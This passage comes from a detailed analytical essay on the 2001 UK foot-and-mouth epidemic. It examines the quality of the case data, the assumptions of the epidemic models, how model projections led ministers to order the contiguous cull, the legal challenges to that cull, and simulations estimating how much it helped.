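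Chis Ster and Ferguson tested how much errors in the infection dates mattered by shifting the dates at random, typically by a day or two, and refitting the model to ten such versions of the data. Their estimate of how susceptible cattle were compared with sheep barely changed, from 6.86 times to 6.94, so random dating errors did little harm. The test would not detect a consistent error, such as vets everywhere judging blisters to be a day younger than they were.

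### Cases without laboratory confirmation

Vets could declare a farm infected on clinical signs alone. The Pirbright laboratory received samples from 1,720 of the 2,026 premises declared infected in Great Britain and confirmed the disease on 1,320 of them, or 77%. *Comparisons of original laboratory results and retrospective analysis by real-time reverse transcriptase-PCR* (Ferris, King and colleagues, 2006) reports no virus, antibody or viral genetic material in samples from the other 23%, and suggests that officials might have over-reported the disease. If the same proportion held for the farms that sent no samples, about 470 of the premises declared infected never had the disease.

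A negative result does not prove that a farm was healthy, because a vet may have sampled the wrong animals or old blisters that no longer held virus. Ferris and colleagues retested some of the samples with a more modern genetic method, and the results broadly agreed with the original ones. The newer method missed one group of viruses from Wales, which had mutated at the site it targeted. The laboratory's negatives were therefore mostly correct for the samples it tested, but retesting could not detect infections that vets had failed to sample properly.

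Vets' firm clinical diagnoses were much more reliable than their suspicions but were still wrong often enough to affect the data. FWi's *Two in three culls needless?* (2001) reported that only 46 of 250 farms slaughtered on suspicion, or 18%, tested positive.

Waiting for laboratory results would have delayed slaughter. A strong sample could give a positive result within hours, but weak and negative samples took several days. Donaldson wrote that faster genetic tests existed, but that his laboratory's contract with the ministry obliged it to use the internationally prescribed tests. The laboratory still often used a genetic test for initial screening, then confirmed the positives with the slower methods.

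False cases distort the estimated growth rate of an epidemic when their share of reported cases changes. If one case in five is false throughout, the total is too high, but the doubling time and the estimate of R are still right. Suppose instead that 90 farms catch the disease in each of two weeks, and vets wrongly add ten in the first week and 30 in the second. Reported cases rise from 100 to 120, so the epidemic appears to be growing by 20% a week when it is not growing. Vets under more pressure, looking at more sheep, could plausibly have produced a similar rise in false cases in March, but we can't tell from the overall figure of 23% whether they did.

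False cases also led to more culling. Tildesley and colleagues counted 3,619 contiguous premises culled over the epidemic, almost two for each infected premises. At that average, 400 false cases would have led to the culling of about 700 adjoining farms that had no infected neighbour. The count is uncertain, since Chis Ster and Ferguson found about 3,103 contiguous premises in the same official records.

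### Differences between species

Donaldson's main complaint about the first Imperial model was that it ignored the species on each farm. The complaint was fair, and later estimates show large differences between cattle and sheep. Chis Ster and Ferguson found that, per animal, cattle were nearly six times as susceptible as sheep and about six times as infectious. They attributed 88% of the infections between 23 February and the end of March to cattle and 12% to sheep, with sheep-to-sheep transmission accounting for about 3%.

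Blood tests after the epidemic support that picture. Thrusfield reports that extensive testing found antibodies in only a few sheep in very few flocks, which suggests that the disease tends to die out among sheep that graze over wide areas. This weakens the case for the 3 km cull, which killed only sheep. The evidence is inconclusive because the culls had already removed many of the flocks at highest risk. Chis Ster and Ferguson also assumed that undiagnosed farms did not infect others, although vets easily missed the disease in sheep.

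Chis Ster and Ferguson estimated that a cow was nearly twice as infectious as a pig, even though pigs breathe out far more virus than cattle. Their estimate reflects how often farms with pigs infected other farms in 2001, which depends on housing, traffic and hygiene as well as biology. It is also based on little data, since 95% of infected premises had no pigs.

### Spread through the air

The shortage of pigs also limited how far the wind could carry the disease. Donaldson and Alexandersen (2002), in *Predicting the spread of foot and mouth disease by airborne virus*, write that the amount of virus reaching the air depends mainly on the strain and the species of the infected animal. Cattle and sheep emit similarly small amounts, less than pigs do.

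The 2001 strain spread poorly through the air between sheep. In *Foot-and-mouth disease virus (O/UKG/2001) is poorly transmitted between sheep* (2008), researchers exposed healthy sheep to the air from two infected sheep for two to 24 hours. They detected virus in the air, but none of the healthy sheep caught it. Airborne spread was probably important when the virus first left the Heddon pig farm and much less important after that.

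The Cambridge-Edinburgh model could reproduce the case curve without any of this information, but a government choosing a policy needed it. If the wind regularly carried the virus between neighbouring farms, hygiene measures would not stop it, and killing the animals downwind might be the only option. Stricter hygiene could prevent many of the same infections without killing healthy herds if people and vehicles were carrying the virus.

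### Spread within a herd

Donaldson also objected that the Imperial model assumed a whole herd became infected at once and excreted virus at the maximum rate until slaughter. In a real herd, a few animals fall ill first and then infect the others, so the farm becomes more infectious over several days. Chis Ster and Ferguson made the same simplification in 2007, as did *Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks* more recently, on the grounds that the disease spreads rapidly within farms.

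Tildesley and colleagues replied by citing a separate study of the 2001 data, which had found no evidence that a farm's infectiousness changed over time. But they acknowledged that this was because the data were too poor to show such a change, which makes their reply weak.

Assuming constant infectiousness affects the comparison between policies. Suppose a farm is infectious for five days before slaughter. If it is equally infectious throughout, killing the animals a day sooner prevents 20% of the infections it would cause. If its infectiousness rises steadily from zero, killing them a day sooner prevents 36%, because the farm is most infectious on the last day. A model with constant infectiousness therefore underestimates the benefit of fast slaughter on infected farms, which was the measure the vets wanted to rely on.

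### Which simplifications change the ranking of policies

Keeling's group defended its model mainly by showing that its conclusions held after corrections. When Tildesley and colleagues corrected the effect of large farms, the general patterns and qualitative conclusions stayed the same. Vets were not persuaded, and in an exchange with Keeling's group in the *Veterinary Record*, Wingfield, Miller and colleagues (2006) discussed the charges that the modellers had overestimated the efficiency of contiguous culling and that their model was too imprecise to choose a strategy for a new outbreak.

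Both sides were partly right, because some simplifications matter more than others. Fitting the model to the case data largely corrects an error that raises or lowers transmission everywhere. Such an error also affects the simulations with and without a cull in much the same way. Errors about timing are more serious, because the neighbour cull works by reaching infected farms before they become infectious.

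The two groups made very different assumptions about that timing. *Disease Prevention versus Data Privacy*, which uses a version of the Keeling model, sets the latent period, the time between a farm catching the infection and becoming infectious, at five days. The farm then spreads the disease for four days before anyone reports it. Chis Ster and Ferguson set the latent period at one day. They also tried two and three days, which mainly made the kernel slightly less local. The case data were evidently compatible with quite different latent periods.

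In the example below, a farm catches the disease on day 0 and reports it on day 9. Vets meet the 24/48-hour target by killing its animals on day 10 and those on neighbouring farms on day 11. Its neighbours are equally likely to catch the disease on any day while it is infectious. An infected neighbour would also report after nine days and be culled a day later.

| | Latent period of five days | Latent period of one day |
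|---|---|---|
| First farm is infectious | Days 5 to 10 | Days 1 to 10 |
| Infectious time of an infected neighbour, without a neighbour cull | 5 days | 9 days |
| Average infectious time with a neighbour cull | 0.1 days | 4.5 days |
| Share of the neighbour's infectious time prevented | 98% | 50% |

With the longer latent period, the cull reaches almost every infected neighbouring farm before it can spread the disease, but with the shorter one, the cull comes too late to prevent half of the spread from those farms. A modeller could fit either version to the epidemic reasonably well, but the two would lead to very different views of the cull.

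The benefit also depends on how many neighbouring farms are infected. Chis Ster and Ferguson estimated that only about 2% of culled contiguous premises, or 62 farms, were infected. The estimate depends on their model, including its assumption that these farms infected no others, but even five times as many infected farms would be only about 10% of those culled. They concluded that the main benefit to expect from such culling was thinning, not the removal of hidden infection.

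### When cattle become infectious

*Relationship Between Clinical Signs and Transmission of an Infectious Disease*, published in *Science* in 2011, directly measured when infected animals become infectious. The experiment was by Charleston and colleagues, including Mark Woolhouse, who had helped to build the Cambridge-Edinburgh model. Earlier researchers had usually judged infectiousness by looking for virus in an animal's blood or secretions, but this team tested whether the animal could infect another. They put one infected animal in with one healthy one for eight hours, repeated this at different stages of the disease, and watched which healthy animals fell ill.

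Cattle were infectious for only 1.7 days on average, starting about half a day after the first signs appeared. Transmission before signs appeared was less than half what the virus measurements had implied. Charleston and colleagues concluded that pre-emptive culling might be unnecessary if vets could find infected animals early and act quickly. Medley (2011) agreed in *Diagnosing the Individual to Control the Epidemic* that removing visibly sick animals might be enough to control an epidemic.

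Early detection is hard to achieve. In 2001 vets typically diagnosed the disease in cattle two days after signs appeared. By the experiment's averages, the first sick cow would have been infectious from half a day after her first signs until just over two days after them, so most of her infectious period would have passed by the time of diagnosis. Daily inspection of neighbouring herds might find her in time, but relying on a worried farmer to telephone probably would not.

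Honhold and colleagues welcomed the result, which agreed with their view that automatic culling had been unnecessary, but they warned against basing policy on it. The experiment used only the 2001 strain and one species, and it tested transmission between two animals, whereas an epidemic depends on transmission between farms. Donaldson was more critical, writing that the team had missed critical time points, treated fever as a specific sign of the disease, and washed away virus in the surroundings between tests.

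The last of these criticisms has held up well. In *Quantifying the Transmission of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in Cattle* (2020), researchers put healthy cattle into contaminated pens for 24 hours, and the disease spread in seven of ten attempts. Some of those pens had held cattle that did not yet show signs of disease.

The most recent experiment contradicts the main finding. Stenfeldt, Humphreys and Arzt (2026), in *Incubation phase transmission of foot-and-mouth disease virus in cattle*, infected two heifers and moved them every 24 hours into a room with a new group of four healthy ones. The first group, exposed on the second day, stayed healthy, but every animal in the three later groups caught the infection. The second group caught it even though the two infected heifers did not develop blisters until a full day after leaving that group. Stenfeldt and colleagues estimated that cattle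 are typically infectious for 1.2 to 2.9 days before signs appear. Including this early spread in a simulation of transmission between farms raised the number of affected farms by 34%.

They attribute the disagreement to the design of the experiments, since a whole day in a group gives the virus many more chances to spread than eight hours with one companion. Group housing is closer to life on a farm, but Stenfeldt and colleagues used a different strain, A24, so their timings may not apply to the virus of 2001. Charleston's result also has some support at the level of whole farms. *Transmission network reconstruction for foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks incorporating farm-level covariates* (2020) worked out which farms had infected which others in Japan's 2010 outbreak, and estimated that farms became infectious about a day after signs appeared.

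Some spread before visible signs now looks likely, at least among cattle that live in groups, so inspecting neighbouring farms and waiting for blisters would have missed some infections in 2001. But the same experiments make a short latent period more plausible, because the heifers were infectious within three days of catching the virus. If farms follow a similar timetable, the neighbour cull would also have come too late to prevent many infections.

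## How model projections became an order to cull neighbouring farms

In March 2001 nobody knew when an infected farm became infectious or how many of its neighbours already had the virus, and ministers acted without this information. Academic modellers had the ministry's case data for about ten days before they presented results. King announced a new policy two days later.

| Date in 2001 | Step |
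|---|---|
| 6 March | Outside scientists meet at the Food Standards Agency and ask for data |
| 15 March | The ministry approves the 3 km cull |
| 21 March | The modellers present their projections at the agency |
| 22 March | The government opens its Cabinet Office crisis committee, 31 days after the abattoir vet raised the alarm; the 3 km cull begins |
| 23 March | King calls for faster slaughter and a wider pre-emptive cull |
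| 26 March | King's Science Group holds its first meeting, on day 35 |
| 27 March | The contiguous cull officially begins |
| 26 April | The government lets vets spare some cattle on contiguous premises |

### How the modellers came in

The models had little influence on the 3 km cull. The ministry approved the slaughter of 700,000 sheep on about 2,000 farms because it feared that sheep from Longtown market had already infected flocks around the Solway Firth. Writing in Vet Times, Donaldson says that of the three new culling methods that spring (the 3 km cull, the contiguous cull and slaughter on suspicion), only the contiguous cull came from mathematical modelling.

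The modellers became involved through the Food Standards Agency, which had no responsibility for animal disease. Closed abattoirs had stopped paying for its meat inspectors, and it faced a bill approaching £1 million. Its chairman, the zoologist John Krebs, wanted to know how long the epidemic would last. *Right man at right time* (Davis, 2001) describes how Krebs invited epidemiologists from five universities and the Institute for Animal Health, which ran Pirbright, to a meeting on 6 March. They told him that the time from diagnosis to slaughter was the key factor, but that they could predict nothing without data. So the case for fast slaughter on infected farms was made before the projections. Krebs contacted the ministry, which agreed within a week to share its records.

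On 12 March the ministry's own modellers had tentatively estimated that the epidemic would total 1,000 to 2,000 cases, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry. On 21 March the outside teams presented much more alarming results, in what Krebs recalled as "a very powerful and electric moment". Ferguson's slides showed that existing policy could lead to 1,000 new cases a day by early May, and that slaughter within 24 hours on infected farms and 48 hours on neighbouring ones could contain the epidemic. Woolhouse, whose Edinburgh team had used a different method, reported that cases were doubling every nine days.

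Simple arithmetic is enough to produce the figure of 1,000 cases a day. Confirmed cases rose from 394 on 20 March to 489 on 23 March, or about 32 a day. If that rate doubled every nine days, it would reach roughly 1,000 a day by 5 May. Anyone who accepted the doubling time therefore had reason to be alarmed. But two teams' agreement on the growth rate was not evidence that killing the neighbours' animals would contain the epidemic. That claim was much harder to check, because it depended on the latent period, the kernel and the number of hidden infections.

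The chief veterinary officer, Jim Scudamore, was dismissive. Farmers Weekly's *Experts to slam DEFRA over virus* reports that his reaction prompted Roy Anderson of Imperial to say the disease was out of control. Anderson said much the same on the BBC's Newsnight that evening. King went straight to the Prime Minister, and Scudamore and Brown were sidelined.

Accounts of 23 March differ on what King proposed. Donaldson says that King announced the 24/48-hour policy. Driver (2001) reported that day, in *Cull may be extended across country*, that King had called for slaughter within 24 hours and a three-kilometre firebreak around infected premises, in which all susceptible animals would be killed. The epidemiological reports released that day suggested doing this nationwide. Brown denied that the government had decided on it and asked where the resources would come from. On 27 March he told Parliament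 that the policy was to kill all susceptible animals on contiguous farms within 48 hours (Hansard, 2001). A circle with a three-kilometre radius covers about 28 square kilometres, so culling only adjoining farms required far less of the ministry.

### What the projections told ministers

The Imperial chart of 29 March came too late to prompt the decision, but it shows the choice as the modellers presented it, with one curve for slow slaughter and another for the 24/48-hour target.

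The curve for the 24/48-hour target assumed that the policy worked as designed, but Brown had told Parliament two days earlier that Cumbria, the worst-hit county, was not yet meeting even the 24-hour target. The other curve used actual delays, so the comparison was with an ideal that nobody had achieved. Hardly anyone disputed the value of killing infected herds faster, but the curves differed in both parts of the policy, so the gap between them does not show how much of the benefit came from faster killing and how much from the neighbour cull.

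The gap between the lines showed the effect of changing the policy if the model was right, not how uncertain the projections were. A deterministic model produces one line for each policy, so to show how far that line might be wrong, the modeller has to run the model again with other plausible inputs, such as a latent period of one day instead of five. The uncertainty was considerable. The same team had warned of up to 1,000 cases a day eight days before the chart showed a peak of about 400 under slow slaughter, although slaughter had sped up in some areas in between. One of the reports released on 23 March included a warning of more than 4,000 cases by June, but at Woolhouse's doubling time the total would have passed 4,000 in the third week of April.

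The forecasts given to the public left out most of this. According to Tim Yeo, the opposition's agriculture spokesman, King gave a worst case on 23 March in which Britain lost up to half its livestock. Farmers Weekly's *Disease has peaked, say scientists* (2001) reported that on 4 April King presented an Imperial forecast that new cases could fall below ten a day by 14 June. He also said that the original projections had been for 65 to 70 cases a day, and that the new policies had cut this to between 40 and 45. These were single estimates, qualified only by words like "could" and "up to". Private Eye, a magazine hostile to the cull, records that on 25 April he showed MPs a graph in which the epidemic ended by 7 June. That was also the date of the postponed general election, so ministers would have welcomed the graph, but the matching dates are not evidence that anyone adjusted it.

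According to the National Academies record, King told the American workshop that the models won support because they were so "precise and vivid" that policymakers and the public could understand them. His explanation is fair, but a deterministic model produces a precise curve however poor its inputs are.

### The Science Group

The scientists Krebs had brought together became the core of King's Science Group. It met 31 times between 26 March and 1 November, daily for the first three weeks. Its first meeting came three days after King had publicly called for the new measures, so the group did not examine them before the government was committed to them.

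Four teams of modellers dominated the meetings. Donaldson recalls that he and Kitching, the two Pirbright experts, were for long periods "spectators to discussions between the modellers". They accepted slaughter within 24 hours on infected premises because it had worked in Britain in 1967–68 and in Denmark in 1982, but they were "vehemently opposed" to culling neighbouring farms within 48 hours. Donaldson wrote this 15 years later, after losing the argument, but the ministry's chief scientist, David Shannon, also said that a formally constituted advisory committee "would have looked very different". Britain had standing expert committees for many emergencies, including an asteroid strike, but none for animal disease.

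Veterinary experts were on both sides of the dispute over culling. Woolhouse was a veterinary epidemiologist, and the InterSpread team, which worked with the ministry's vets, also found in favour of pre-emptive culling. Davis reports that many academic veterinary scientists were content with the policy, though some were angry that modellers' advice had overtaken that of experienced vets. Several ministry and Pirbright vets later set out the opposing case. *Destructive tension*, by Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, argues that traditional methods had controlled the spread a week before the contiguous cull began.

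The government did not always act on the modellers' advice. The Science Group unanimously supported vaccinating 200,000 housed cattle in Cumbria before they went out to spring pasture, and letting them live afterwards. The government accepted the case but would not proceed without the support of farmers, vets, the food industry and consumers, a condition it did not set for the contiguous cull. The National Farmers' Union and the food industry resisted, and the cattle were not vaccinated.

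### Why a neighbour rule suited the ministry

Tracing had broken down in the worst areas. Brown told Parliament that tracing sheep had been difficult and sometimes impossible, partly because dealers had sold animals around the edges of markets without recording the sales. Even without knowing where the sheep went, a vet can use a map to identify the farms next to an infected one.

The rule also saved veterinary time, at least in theory. The Independent's *The slaughter will take time, but Maff prefers that to the alternative* reports that there were 473 ministry vets and 661 temporary ones, and that a vet had to carry out or supervise each killing. A vet who had been on an infected farm then had to stay away from other farms for a set period, so each visit took more than a day of a vet's time. Inspecting a neighbouring herd daily through a 14-day incubation period would take 14 visits. A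 slaughter team had to come only once, although it left carcasses to dispose of.

Ministers also had a trade reason to prefer slaughter. King explained that vaccination would have delayed the resumption of exports by another year, and that the vaccinated animals would eventually have had to be killed anyway, because no internationally recognised test could tell them from infected ones. By late March ministers also badly needed a policy that looked equal to the crisis, because Brown's premature reassurance had lost them the trust of many farmers. *Impact of Foot and Mouth Disease*, a House of Commons committee report, called the cull "a response to a desperate situation" (quoted in Campbell and Lee, 2003, *The Power to Panic*).

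### What happened on the farms

The slaughter teams were already behind when the order came. On 27 March, more than a quarter of a million animals were waiting to be killed. Yeo told Parliament that in the latest 24 hours vets had marked another 48,000 for slaughter and the teams had killed only 31,000. At that rate of killing, the backlog would take over eight days to clear, even with no new cases. Brown replied that the situation was unprecedented and that nothing he could do would be popular.

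Some of the remedy was organisational. On 19 March the ministry put senior administrators in charge of operations in Cumbria and Devon, which freed vets for veterinary work, and troops arrived in the two counties that week. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry found that the civilians had lacked logistical skill. Labour and diggers could be hired from contractors, as the brigadier who led the effort in Cumbria pointed out. By 27 March vets were also confirming more than 95% of cases on clinical signs alone. Devon had begun to meet the 24-hour target, but Tildesley and colleagues conclude that officials rarely met either the 24-hour or the 48-hour target over the epidemic as a whole.

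Accounts differed even on when the 24 hours began. Brown counted from the first report of disease, whereas Donaldson and the press reports of the Imperial forecast counted from confirmation. The difference is small if a vet confirms the disease on the first visit, and large if the farm has to wait for a visit or a laboratory result.

Enforcement varied widely between the ministry's 18 local disease control centres. Before the contiguous cull, nearly all the main centres culled less than one dangerous contact or contiguous farm per infected premises. In the five weeks of the full policy, the main centres without a 3 km cull raised their pre-emptive culls to between three and seven farms per case. Carlisle, which handled 44% of all infected premises, consistently culled the fewest dangerous contacts and contiguous farms per case. The rule was therefore enforced least in the area with the most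 disease, although the 3 km cull partly made up for that.

Vets could also cull only part of a holding if they thought the rest had not been exposed. They tended to cull sheep and leave cattle, and the neighbouring farms they culled had fewer animals than infected premises did. Tildesley and colleagues point out that disease control called for the opposite, because large farms and farms with cattle were at higher risk. The vets' choices may have been an understandable compromise with farmers who would give up a few sheep but not a dairy herd. Whatever the reason, the cull that was carried out was not the one in the Imperial projection, and anyone later estimating what "the contiguous cull" achieved has to specify which one they mean.

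Farmers had been uneasy since the 3 km cull, when Just Food reported that some were thinking of barring officials from their land. The contiguous cull strengthened opposition. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) describes a letter in which Devon vets denounced the slaughter of healthy cattle and warned that the county was on the verge of "civil war". The vets proposed keeping the cattle in barns and culling the sheep. The National Beef Association complained that only 25% of the 425,000 cattle slaughtered by late April had been on infected premises, according to *Contiguous cull ‘needless’* (Farmers Weekly, 2001). That figure looks too low, since the share for the whole epidemic was just over half, according to the official database.

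Then a live calf, soon named Phoenix, turned up under a pile of slaughtered animals in Devon. On the evening of 25 April, with her picture in the newspapers, Downing Street announced a change of policy. Brown set out the details in Parliament the next day. Vets would still kill all dangerous contacts, and sheep and pigs on contiguous premises. They could spare cattle on those premises if the farm had adequate precautions against infection, and would inspect the spared cattle regularly. Rare breeds of sheep and some hill flocks would be handled separately, with blood tests.

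In Hansard (2001), Brown insists that this was a refinement and not a relaxation, and Yeo replies that Downing Street changed the policy because of newspaper pictures. Brown could give a respectable reason for the change, since new cases had fallen from 43 a day in the week to 1 April to 16 a day in the week to 22 April, and King and Scudamore had jointly advised it. The timing still suggests that publicity about the calf hastened it. Kahn goes further and writes that public concern for animals ended the strategy, but the culling of neighbours' sheep and pigs continued, and even Carlisle still culled about two farms pre-emptively for each new case.

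### The dispute over legality

The Animal Health Act 1981 allowed the minister to slaughter animals that had foot-and-mouth, were suspected of having it, had been in contact with infected animals, or appeared to the minister to have been "in any way exposed to the infection". It did not allow the slaughter of healthy, unexposed animals just to leave the virus fewer animals to infect.

Campbell and Lee, of Cardiff Law School, argue that most of the slaughter was beyond the government's legal powers. They say that animals count as exposed only if there is some reasonable suspicion that infection has reached those particular animals, and that the cull went ahead without any. They draw heavily on an opinion by the barrister Stephen Tromans that circulated during the epidemic.

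Their description of the policy is partly wrong. They write that the contiguous cull typically killed every animal within three kilometres of a suspected farm, which confuses it with the 3 km cull. The mistake matters because a herd just across a fence from infected cattle is much easier to call exposed than one three kilometres away. The ministry defined contiguous premises as a type of dangerous contact, where animals "may have been exposed to infection on neighbouring infected premises", which is close to the wording of the Act. But under an automatic rule, nobody checks whether a given herd, perhaps housed in a barn half a mile from the boundary, really had been exposed.

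The scientific case for the cull also fitted the law badly. Chis Ster and Ferguson later concluded that the cull's main benefit was probably thinning, which the 1981 Act did not mention. At a debate reported by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), a speaker objected that very few of the other farms culled had tested positive. The reply was that this was unsurprising because the aim was to slaughter the animals before the disease spread. That answer was reasonable as epidemiology, but it could have helped farmers challenge the cull in court.

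In May 2002 Lord Whitty, a junior minister, set out the government's public position in the House of Lords. He said that the cull was legal under the 1981 Act, that the European Commission had approved of the approach, and that English and Scottish courts had upheld it (Hansard 2002). According to Campbell and Lee, he told the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry on the same day that legality "had been an issue". Scudamore said in evidence that there had been fears from the start that the cull was unlikely to be legal.

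The courts never decisively settled whether the contiguous cull was lawful. Lord Whitty was relying on two first-instance rulings, Westerhall in Scotland in April 2001 and Winslade in England in May. Campbell and Lee count 14 further cases that the ministry brought in England and Wales against farmers who resisted, as well as at least 200 other proceedings that it dropped. Of the 14, it withdrew from 11 and lost two of the other three. Its most damaging defeat was the Upton case of 21 June, when a judge refused to order the slaughter of animals that the ministry called dangerous contacts. The animals turned out to be healthy. After that, according to a critic in the Lords, the ministry almost invariably backed down when anyone challenged the cull legally (Hansard, 2002).

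Some of the withdrawals probably did show that the ministry doubted its own case, as Campbell and Lee conclude of them all. But a case could also lapse because the policy had changed in April, or because the herd had stayed healthy past the incubation period and there was no longer any reason to kill it. Delay therefore helped farmers who could hold out. It hurt the rest, because a 48-hour target left almost no time to find a solicitor, and the Upton ruling came 12 weeks after the cull began, when most of the animals were already dead. Campbell and Lee also cite a barrister's statement that, on the best information available, none of those who resisted had infected animals. These farmers were not a random sample, since those with most reason to think their stock healthy were the most likely to resist, but that is a reason to take such objections seriously.

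### The Animal Health Act 2002

Parliament changed the law the following year, after several government defeats in the Lords. The 2002 Act added a third category to the slaughter power, covering any animals the Secretary of State thinks should be slaughtered "with a view to ...". The animals need not have been infected or exposed. The Act also strengthened the powers to enforce slaughter when an owner refused, and obliged the government to consider whether vaccination would be more appropriate.

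Campbell and Lee regard the new power as an admission that the old one had been inadequate. The government's consultation paper supports their view, since it described culling "in a wider range of circumstances than is at present possible". Lord Whitty said the purpose was to clarify and extend the law. A government may sensibly clarify a disputed power without conceding that it acted unlawfully. It could also argue that the old law already covered contiguous farms, because their animals had been exposed, and that only wider firebreaks needed new authority. That argument is reasonable for a farm next to an infected herd, but much weaker for the flocks in the 3 km cull.

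They also objected that nobody could say when or how ministers would use such a broad power. The amended law requires the government to publish the criteria and procedures it must follow before ordering a pre-emptive cull. The government first published its slaughter protocol for England and Wales in 2011, nine years after the Act.

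## Whether the neighbouring-farm cull ended the epidemic

Reported cases began to fall about a week after the contiguous cull started, so it was easy to credit the cull with ending the epidemic. *The UK foot-and-mouth disease outbreak* (Haydon, Kao and Kitching, 2004) reported that people still disagreed three years later. Some believed untried methods had caused unnecessary slaughter, while others believed quantitative analysis had led to policies that significantly curtailed the epidemic.

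The epidemic stopped growing before the cull could have had much effect, so the cull did not cause the turnaround. It may still have sped up the decline. The main simulations suggest that the cull reduced the number of farms losing their animals by 13% to 21%, but they rely on assumptions that critics dispute. The field comparisons are too weak to confirm or rule out a benefit of that size.

### When the spread of infection peaked

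Vets recorded each case on the day they confirmed the disease, several days after the farm was infected, so an analyst has to count back from confirmed cases to find when the virus was spreading fastest. Confirmed cases rose steeply until 27 March, stayed at 40 to 50 a day for about a week, and then fell faster than they had risen. In *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic*, the government vet Mansley took 27 March as the peak and subtracted five days for incubation, which puts the peak of new infections at 22 March. In Devon and in Dumfries and Galloway, confirmed cases peaked on 22 March, so the same method puts the peak of new infections there at 17 March.

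Donaldson, in Vet Times, gives dates a day earlier, 16 March for Dumfries and Galloway and 21 March at the latest for the whole country. On the evening of 21 March, Anderson told Newsnight viewers that the infection would not peak for many weeks.

These dates are approximate. Cases stayed level from 27 March to 2 April, so an analyst could count back from any day in that week. The delay is also uncertain. Five days allows for incubation but not for the time farmers and vets needed to notice and confirm the disease. In the data that Chis Ster and Ferguson used, the average time from infection to report was almost nine days from April onwards, although that figure depends on vets' estimates of when each farm caught the disease. Counting back nine days from the start of the plateau gives 18 March, and counting back five days from its end gives 28 March.

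Incubation periods also vary between animals, so even a sudden drop in infections would appear as a gradual decline in reported cases. On 26 March, confirming cases on clinical signs alone became official policy. Where vets had been waiting for laboratory results, this brought confirmations forward by several days and may have raised the count just as it was peaking.

Even the latest of these dates is too early for the cull to have caused the peak. The cull officially started on 27 March (Mansley puts it a day earlier and Donaldson two days later), and the slaughter teams took time to reach the farms. In Dumfries and Galloway the median delay for a contiguous farm was five days (Thrusfield, Mansley and colleagues, 2005, *The foot-and-mouth disease epidemic in Dumfries and Galloway, 2001. 2*). An infection prevented by a cull on 27 March would otherwise have appeared in the figures between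 about 1 and 5 April.

Chis Ster and Ferguson estimate that only 34 of the 4,498 farms culled pre-emptively between 31 March and 1 May were infected. Killing herds that were incubating the disease could have lowered the case count sooner, because those herds never became reported cases, but 34 farms are far too few to explain the fall in cases that month.

The epidemic's growth had been slowing since the start. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* describes a relative growth rate that fell in inverse proportion to time, so it was about half as high on day 40 as on day 20. The movement ban, faster slaughter on infected farms and a shortage of uninfected farms near existing cases could each have slowed growth, but the case curve can't show how much each contributed.

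### What remained after the peak

Mansley considers the spread controlled once weekly new cases start to fall. This is a sensible test of whether an epidemic has stopped growing, but it does not show how many more farms will catch the disease. Suppose vets report 300 cases in the peak week. If cases then fall by 10% a week, another 2,700 farms will become infected, but if they fall by 30% a week, only another 700 will.

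The difference mattered in 2001 because, by the daily counts, roughly 1,100 of the 2,026 infected premises were reported after the plateau ended. New cases fell from 43 a day to 16 over the three weeks to 22 April, so each week had about 72% as many as the one before. If that figure would have been 85% without the contiguous cull, then by the same arithmetic the cull prevented more than 900 cases but did not change the date of the peak.

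The timing argument is therefore strong evidence against the modellers' claim in March that only a neighbour cull could stop the epidemic growing, but weak evidence that the cull did nothing. To estimate the cull's effect on the decline, we need to know how quickly cases would have fallen without it.

### Simulating the epidemic without the cull

The early estimates covered several policies at once. When Ferguson and colleagues called extended culling essential to the degree of control achieved, they meant the culling programmes as a whole. A University of Cambridge press release on work by Keeling's group reported that local culls had more than halved the number of farms losing livestock. That figure and the group's later threefold estimate both include the benefit of culling traced contacts, a policy the vets supported.

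Tildesley and colleagues tested the effect of the contiguous cull alone. They ran their version of the Cambridge-Edinburgh model from the situation at the start of the 2001 epidemic, changing what happened to contiguous farms but keeping the other culls and the slaughter delays as they had been. Their main measure was the total number of farms culled for any reason, so a policy that prevented infections but increased that total counted as worse. The ranges in the table contain 95% of the simulated epidemics.

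| Treatment of contiguous farms | Farms culled, average | Range | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
| Some culled, lowest-risk farms first | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| Some culled, chosen at random | 10,413 | 8,504–11,796 | 208 |
| All culled | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | – | 220 |

Tildesley and colleagues place the real policy between culling neighbouring farms at random and culling those at lowest risk, because vets tended to cull small sheep farms and spare cattle. On that basis, the contiguous cull saved between 1,700 and 2,700 farms and shortened the epidemic by about four months. They estimate that a better choice of farms would have saved another 1,000 to 2,000 and shortened the epidemic by up to one more month.

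The four ranges overlap a great deal, and the real total of 10,598 lies inside all of them. So in this model, an epidemic of the size Britain had could have happened with no contiguous cull or with a complete one. The cull still made a difference on average in the simulations. If the totals follow a bell curve, a run without the cull would end with more farms culled than a run with random selection about nine times in ten, and more than a run with lowest-risk selection about eight times in ten. But Britain had only one epidemic, and we can't tell from its final size whether the cull worked.

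The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. They show how much simulated epidemics vary by chance when the model's parameters stay fixed, and would be wider if they included uncertainty about the latent period or the transmission kernel.

The benefit also depended on location. Tildesley and colleagues also simulated outbreaks starting in single counties, assuming that slaughter met the 24/48-hour target. In Devon, the contiguous cull reduced the average number of farms culled from 1,029 to 469. It also made very large outbreaks much less likely, cutting the top of the range from 5,909 farms to 765. In areas with fewer livestock, the cull raised the average slightly, from 30 farms to 32 in Surrey, from 28 to 29 in Norfolk and from 123 to 139 in Gwent.

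They conclude that culling too little is a much greater risk than culling too much. That follows from these figures if only the number of farms matters, but it leaves out the loss of farmers' cooperation and the cost of killing healthy herds. It also depends on the model's transmission rate being about right. When they lowered the rate far enough, the best policy became slaughter only on infected premises and dangerous contacts.

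### What the simulations take for granted

The modellers could not observe the effect of the cull directly, so they fitted a model to the actual epidemic and then removed the cull from the model. Their answer depends on whether the model correctly explains why cases fell in April. If farmers had become much more careful about visitors and vehicles, for example, a model with constant transmission rates would attribute some of the resulting fall in cases to culling.

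Chis Ster and Ferguson's results offer some support for the modellers. Their model used the actual dates of culls and allowed the infectiousness of cattle to change on 31 March. If better hygiene had caused the decline, infectiousness should have dropped after that date. Instead it rose by more than a third, which they suggest may reflect worse hygiene or more breaches of the movement controls. However, the model's second period runs until October, so careless behaviour in the summer could hide an improvement in April.

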